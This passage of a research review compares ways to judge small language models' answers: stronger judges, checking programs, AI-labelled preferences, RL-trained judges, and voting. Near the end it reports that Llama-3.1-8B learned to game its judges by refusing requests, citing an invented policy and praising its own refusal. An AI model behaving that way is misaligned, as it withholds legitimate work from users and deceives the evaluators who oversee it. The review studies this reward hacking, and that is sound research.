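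They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward signal. In 22 cases, the model's answer under greedy decoding stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more certain of it. Two wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong.

Yet the same kind of training could help on problems outside the training set. He and colleagues trained a model on six problems, one at a time, where its highest-scoring attempt was usually wrong. The model then correctly answered two other problems it had been getting wrong. They take this to mean that confidence can be a good guide on one problem even if it is a poor one on another. However, both test problems had also improved when the model was trained on them directly, so almost any sharpening might have corrected them. A random sample of unseen problems would be a fairer test.

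Researchers can check whether a gain goes beyond sharpening by comparing the trained model with the starting model's majority vote, and by counting how many problems each model solves at least once in many attempts. They also need results for individual problems, because average accuracy can rise even when a model loses some problems. In a majority-vote study that Gupta and Joshi cite, three models together lost 21.6% of the problems and newly learned 0.7%, while their single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

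## Experiments that replace or retrain the judge

If bad judging holds a small model back, its answers should improve when something else judges them. Qi and colleagues saw this improvement when they replaced the verdicts of small Gemma models with true labels. Other researchers have had a small model write the answers and a larger model, a program, or a small model trained to judge evaluate them.

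### One reviser with different judges

*Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaMA-2-13B-chat and Gemma-7B-it, both now several generations old. It split revision between a judge, which decides whether an answer needs revising, and a "refiner", which writes a critique and a new answer.

Each small model produced the training data for its own refiner. The model wrote ten solutions to every training question, and software marked each solution right or wrong by checking its final answer against an answer key. The model then received a wrong solution alongside a right one to the same question and commented on each step of the wrong one. Having the right solution for comparison makes mistakes easier to find.

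Software discarded any critique that skipped a step, misquoted one or failed to end with the correct answer. The model then used each remaining critique to try to fix the wrong solution, and the critique stayed in the data only if the new answer was right. The worked example for this step leaves out the last comment, which would have given the answer away. On GSM8K, 14,499 of LLaMA's 56,843 critiques and 4,623 of Gemma's 52,669 remained.

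Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model to write a critique and a correction from only the question and the wrong solution. They cut off every training critique after the first mistake, because finding all the mistakes is much harder without a correct solution to compare against.

They then combined each refiner with different judges. The self-trained judge was a copy of the small model, fine-tuned to classify its own solutions using labels from the answer key. The GPT-4 judge was given a few worked examples, and the oracle judge was the answer key. The table gives percent accuracy. The MATH test contains only 181 easy problems, and the last three tests are multiple-choice.

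| Model | Test | First answer | Self-trained judge | GPT-4 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | GSM8K | 37.2 | 37.5 | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | MATH | 23.8 | 23.8 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | CommonSenseQA | 69.7 | 69.7 | 72.4 | 86.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | QASC | 65.9 | 65.6 | 68.1 | 78.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | RiddleSense | 57.6 | 57.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |
| Gemma-7B | GSM8K | 36.3 | 36.7 | 42.5 | 47.4 |
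| Gemma-7B | MATH | 27.1 | 27.1 | 39.2 | 44.2 |
| Gemma-7B | CommonSenseQA | 67.2 | 67.5 | 75.0 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-7B | QASC | 65.0 | 65.2 | 72.8 | 77.3 |
| Gemma-7B | RiddleSense | 57.1 | 56.8 | 64.9 | 72.7 |

The self-trained judge never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points. With GPT-4 as the judge, the average gain was 4.3 points for LLaMA and 8.3 for Gemma. With the oracle, it was 12.8 and 14.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge limits self-correction much more than the refiner does.

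The self-trained judge was nevertheless better than chance. The published revision rates imply that on GSM8K it accepted about 95% of LLaMA's right answers and 73% of the wrong ones, while GPT-4 accepted 85% of the right answers and 8% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the answers the self-trained judge accepted would have raised accuracy from 37% to about 44%, partly by discarding hard questions. Revision barely improved accuracy because the judge sent few wrong answers to the refiner, which fixed few of them.

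The refiner was weak at mathematics even when a perfect judge, the oracle, told it which answers were wrong. It repaired 14% of LLaMA's wrong answers on GSM8K and 17% of Gemma's. Before fine-tuning, these shares were 4% and 2%, so a better judge would have achieved little without fine-tuning. On CommonSenseQA, LLaMA's refiner repaired 54% of wrong answers, about twice as many as guessing among the other four options would.

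A larger judge can also lower accuracy. In a follow-up on GSM8K, a LLaMA model already fine-tuned on its own correct solutions started at 42.7% accuracy. Revision with GPT-4 as the judge raised this to 46.3%, but GPT-3.5 lowered it to 31.5%, which means that at least 26% of the right answers became wrong. The self-trained judge left accuracy at 42.8%, even though it had a lower F1 score, a common measure of classification accuracy, than GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues had tuned the self-trained judge's threshold on questions with known answers so that it requested a revision only when this was likely to help, an advantage that F1 doesn't measure.

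### Checking with a program

A program can do some of the checking that small models do badly. In *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025), Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct checked calculations with three to ten three-digit numbers. Half of the calculations gave results that were wrong by up to 5%. The model became less accurate as the calculations grew longer, but most of this decline disappeared when it wrote a short Python program to do the check and software ran it.

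In the full method, the model writes 64 solutions to a problem and up to four checking programs for each. The method keeps a solution if at least one program confirms it. The same base model, with separately trained add-on parameters, then scores the remaining solutions, and the method selects the final answer with the highest total score. To teach the model to write programs and verdicts, Kang and colleagues trained it on examples from GPT-4o-mini, a larger model.

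They report how the 1-billion-parameter judge classified 32,000 solutions to MATH-500 problems, 27% of which were right.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdicts | 78% | 18% | 62% |
| Written verdicts and programs | 74% | 8% | 77% |

The programs removed 2,231 of the 4,179 wrong answers that had passed under the written verdicts, but also removed 286 right ones. These counts pool answers to different problems, whereas final accuracy depends on choosing between answers to the same problem. Final accuracy also rose, by 5.2 points on MATH-500 and 2.7 on GSM8K.

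The programs are best at catching slips in calculation. In one problem, the task is to find $x$ if half of $3x-9$ equals $x+37$. The model doubled 37 to get 374, arrived at 383, and then approved every step in its written verdict. The program solved the equation itself and rejected that answer.

Errors in setting up a problem are harder to catch this way, because a model that misreads the question can repeat the misreading in its program. The programs helped most in algebra, number theory and probability, but accuracy fell in geometry and on the hardest problems. A faulty program can also reject a correct answer, which the method then cannot recover. One program did this when it compared a decimal with an exact square root and reported a mismatch.

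Kang and colleagues attribute the benefit to small models' limited memory. They prove that a model checking sums of numbers below $M$ must store an amount of information that grows with $M^3$, while a model with a calculator needs to store none. The proof treats addition as a table of facts to memorize, though a model could learn the rule for carrying digits instead. The experiment with long calculations is better evidence that small models need the help.

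For factual questions, the tool searches Wikipedia and retrieves three passages. This raised the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1% on health questions and from 27.3% to 32.7% on history. With documents that GPT-4o wrote for each question, accuracy reached 43.0% on health and 38.7% on history. Those documents may contain the answer, in which case the model is comparing answers with a reference.

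Kang and colleagues also report that the 1-billion-parameter model with programs outperformed Llama-3.1-8B, but that comparison sets the best of up to 64 answers against one answer from the larger model. In a fairer comparison, where both judges chose from the same 64 answers, the 1-billion-parameter judge with programs beat an 8-billion-parameter judge without them.

### Labels from smaller and larger models

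The judge's size mattered less in an experiment on summaries. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which follows the same steps as RLHF but takes its preference labels from a language model. They trained PaLM 2 XS, a small model in Google's PaLM 2 family, to summarise Reddit posts, and asked people to compare its summaries from before and after reinforcement learning.

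People preferred the new summaries 73% of the time when humans supplied the labels, 71% when the much larger PaLM 2 L did, and 68% when an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS did. The two-point difference between human and PaLM 2 L labels was not statistically significant, so the three-point difference between the two AI labellers may also be due to chance.

Smaller labellers had more position bias. Lee and colleagues reduced its effect by asking the labeller about each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities. They also trained the preference model on these probabilities instead of on firm choices, so judgements close to 50/50 had less influence.

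PaLM 2 XS did even better when it scored answers directly during training, without a preference model. People preferred the resulting summaries 74% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the same method won 66% of comparisons. The judge in that experiment was the same model that training started from, and it stayed fixed throughout, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that a frozen judge is safer.

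These results don't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues. A judge of summaries can compare each summary with the original post in its prompt, but a judge of mathematics solutions has nothing similar to check against. People's preferences are also a looser standard than an answer key. PaLM 2 XS may not count as small by the definition used here, since its size is unknown.

### Judges trained with reinforcement learning

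A developer can train a small judge instead of using a larger one. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about two answers and pick the better one. They used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict.

The researchers built 22,000 training pairs in ways that told them which answer was worse. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer did not match the known solution. For 17,000 chat prompts, a model altered the prompt and answered the altered version, and that answer was used as the worse one. For example, if the prompt asked for a vegetarian dinner, the worse answer might suggest a quick dinner with chicken.

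The table shows percent accuracy before and after training, with an untrained 70-billion-parameter model for comparison. In the last two rows, a pair counts as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | After J1 training | Llama 3.3 70B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 |
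| PPE, human preference | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 |
| PPE, correctness | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 48.3 | 52.2 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 |

The trained judge matched or beat the much larger one on two benchmarks, but Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to select the model, which may have inflated its RewardBench score. On correctness in PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), it gained less than five points and still chose wrongly 41% of the time. Its accuracy was 70% on mathematics but only 53% to 54% on graduate-level science, programming and following instructions. Being able to spot an answer to the wrong question may not help a judge much in choosing between two answers to the right one.

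Part of the improvement came from reducing position bias. On JudgeBench, the untrained model was right 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other. After training, it was right 63.1% and 51.4% of the time. The average rose by about two points, while the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by ten. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders raised that share further, to 45.4%.

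Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge to score answers one at a time, as many self-reward loops do. On the PPE correctness pairs, it gave the better answer a higher score 53.8% of the time, up from 42.9%, but ties also fell from 25.1% to 9.4%. If a coin toss settled the ties, accuracy would have risen from 55.5% to 58.5%, so most of the apparent gain came from breaking ties.

### Training answerers with the new judges

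Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge can improve another model, which a benchmark score doesn't show. They fine-tuned Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce scores from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model that served as the oracle. Some judges learned to give only a score, and others also learned to write out the oracle's reasoning first. The researchers then used the judges' scores as the reward to train three answerers of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

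After fine-tuning, judges that gave only a score and judges that reasoned first agreed with the oracle to similar degrees, but they had very different effects in training. With the score-only judges, the answerers' rewards kept rising while the oracle's scores for their answers eventually fell. This happened to Llama-3.1-8B even with a 14-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first, the same model earned high scores from both the judge and the oracle.

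Llama got those high scores by learning to refuse the request, cite an invented policy against it and add a note calling the refusal appropriate. The judging instructions already included a rule against answers designed to win high scores. The trick worked on the small judge, the oracle and GPT-4.1, which rated Llama's answers above Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark. This weakens any claim of success that rests only on a larger model's verdict, including claims based on the GPT-4 win rates reported for self-reward loops.

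Training a judge for a narrower task can still help. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a planner, a model whose written reasoning guides a second model. The reward depends partly on whether the second model succeeds and partly on the quality of the reasoning. The average score was 54.89% with a reward model trained on sound and deliberately damaged reasoning, compared with 51.54% with an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge. The paper suggests that the untrained judge scored fluent reasoning with subtle mistakes too highly. Noise in its scores also matters more under GRPO, which compares only a few answers at a time.

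### Whether a trained judge still makes a self-reward loop

A loop is self-rewarding if the model learns to judge from outside labels and then judges its own answers, as in the work of Yuan and colleagues. However, gains from such a loop aren't evidence that a model can improve without outside information, because the labels provided some. A loop with a separate judge is not self-rewarding, even if the judge is the same size and fine-tuned from the same base model.

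Whether the judge works on prompts without labels matters more to developers. If it works only on labeled prompts, they could use the labels to train the answerer directly. Zhang and colleagues did this by fine-tuning LLaMA on its own correct solutions, which raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 37.2% to 42.7%. This gain was larger than the one the original model got from revision with GPT-4 as the judge, and the fine-tuned model needs no judge when in use.

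The evidence is mixed on whether trained judges carry over to new prompts. The self-trained LLaMA judge had an F1 score of 51 on GSM8K, which it had trained on, but 36 on MATH. The refiner carried over better, which suggests that judging depends more on having seen similar questions than refining does. J1's gains extended beyond its training data but were small in programming and science.

### Repeated verdicts and panels

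Asking the same judge several times requires no new labels, but it corrects only some errors. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is its true quality $u$, plus a bias $b$ that is the same every time, plus random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ scores is then

$$\bar{s} = u + b + \bar{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{Var}(\bar{\varepsilon}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Averaging 16 scores cuts the typical random error to a quarter of its original size but leaves $b$ unchanged. If the judge overrates long answers by one point, the average of a thousand scores for a long answer will still be about one point too high.

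J1's results show how much of the error can be shared across a judge's repeated verdicts. Whitehouse and colleagues raised accuracy on the PPE correctness pairs from 59.2% to 61.9% by taking the majority of 32 verdicts. If every verdict had an independent 59.2% chance of being right, the majority would have been right about 85% of the time. Voting helped most in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.6%, and added only 0.3 points on human preferences.

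Voting can also reduce the harm from a bad judge without making the judge useful. When Zhang and colleagues sampled ten verdicts from GPT-3.5, revision still lowered LLaMA's accuracy, but by 4.6 points instead of 11.2.

A panel of different models can remove errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they share. Panels of three hardly helped in Laddha and colleagues' tests. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains one compact judge to reproduce a panel's deliberation, which avoids running several models.

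Sampling more answers may be a better use of compute than sampling more verdicts. Zhang and colleagues had LLaMA write ten solutions to each GSM8K problem and weighted each solution's vote by the self-trained judge's score. This raised accuracy from 37.2% to 44.3% without any revision, while a single revision with GPT-4 as the judge reached only 41.4%. Some of the gain from weighted voting comes from voting alone, which needs no judge.

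### What each kind of judge costs

A stronger judge costs little to set up, but the developer pays for every verdict and may have to send the answers to outside computers. Lee and colleagues estimated that labels from a large model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Paying per verdict is easier to justify for a fixed set of training labels than for checking every answer the deployed model gives.

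A small judge avoids the fee, but its reasoning still takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train each answerer and another 32 to run the reasoning judge, for about 120 hours. They also found that reinforcement learning on the oracle's scores alone was not enough to train the judge. It also needed examples of the oracle's reasoning, so the method can't use an oracle whose reasoning is hidden.

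Zhang and colleagues' self-trained judge and refiner took only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as generating a single answer, while ten weighted solutions took 4.5 times as long. T1 can require eight written verdicts and four programs for each of 64 solutions, or 768 checks per problem. Most of the compute goes to writing these checks, since running the programs takes little.
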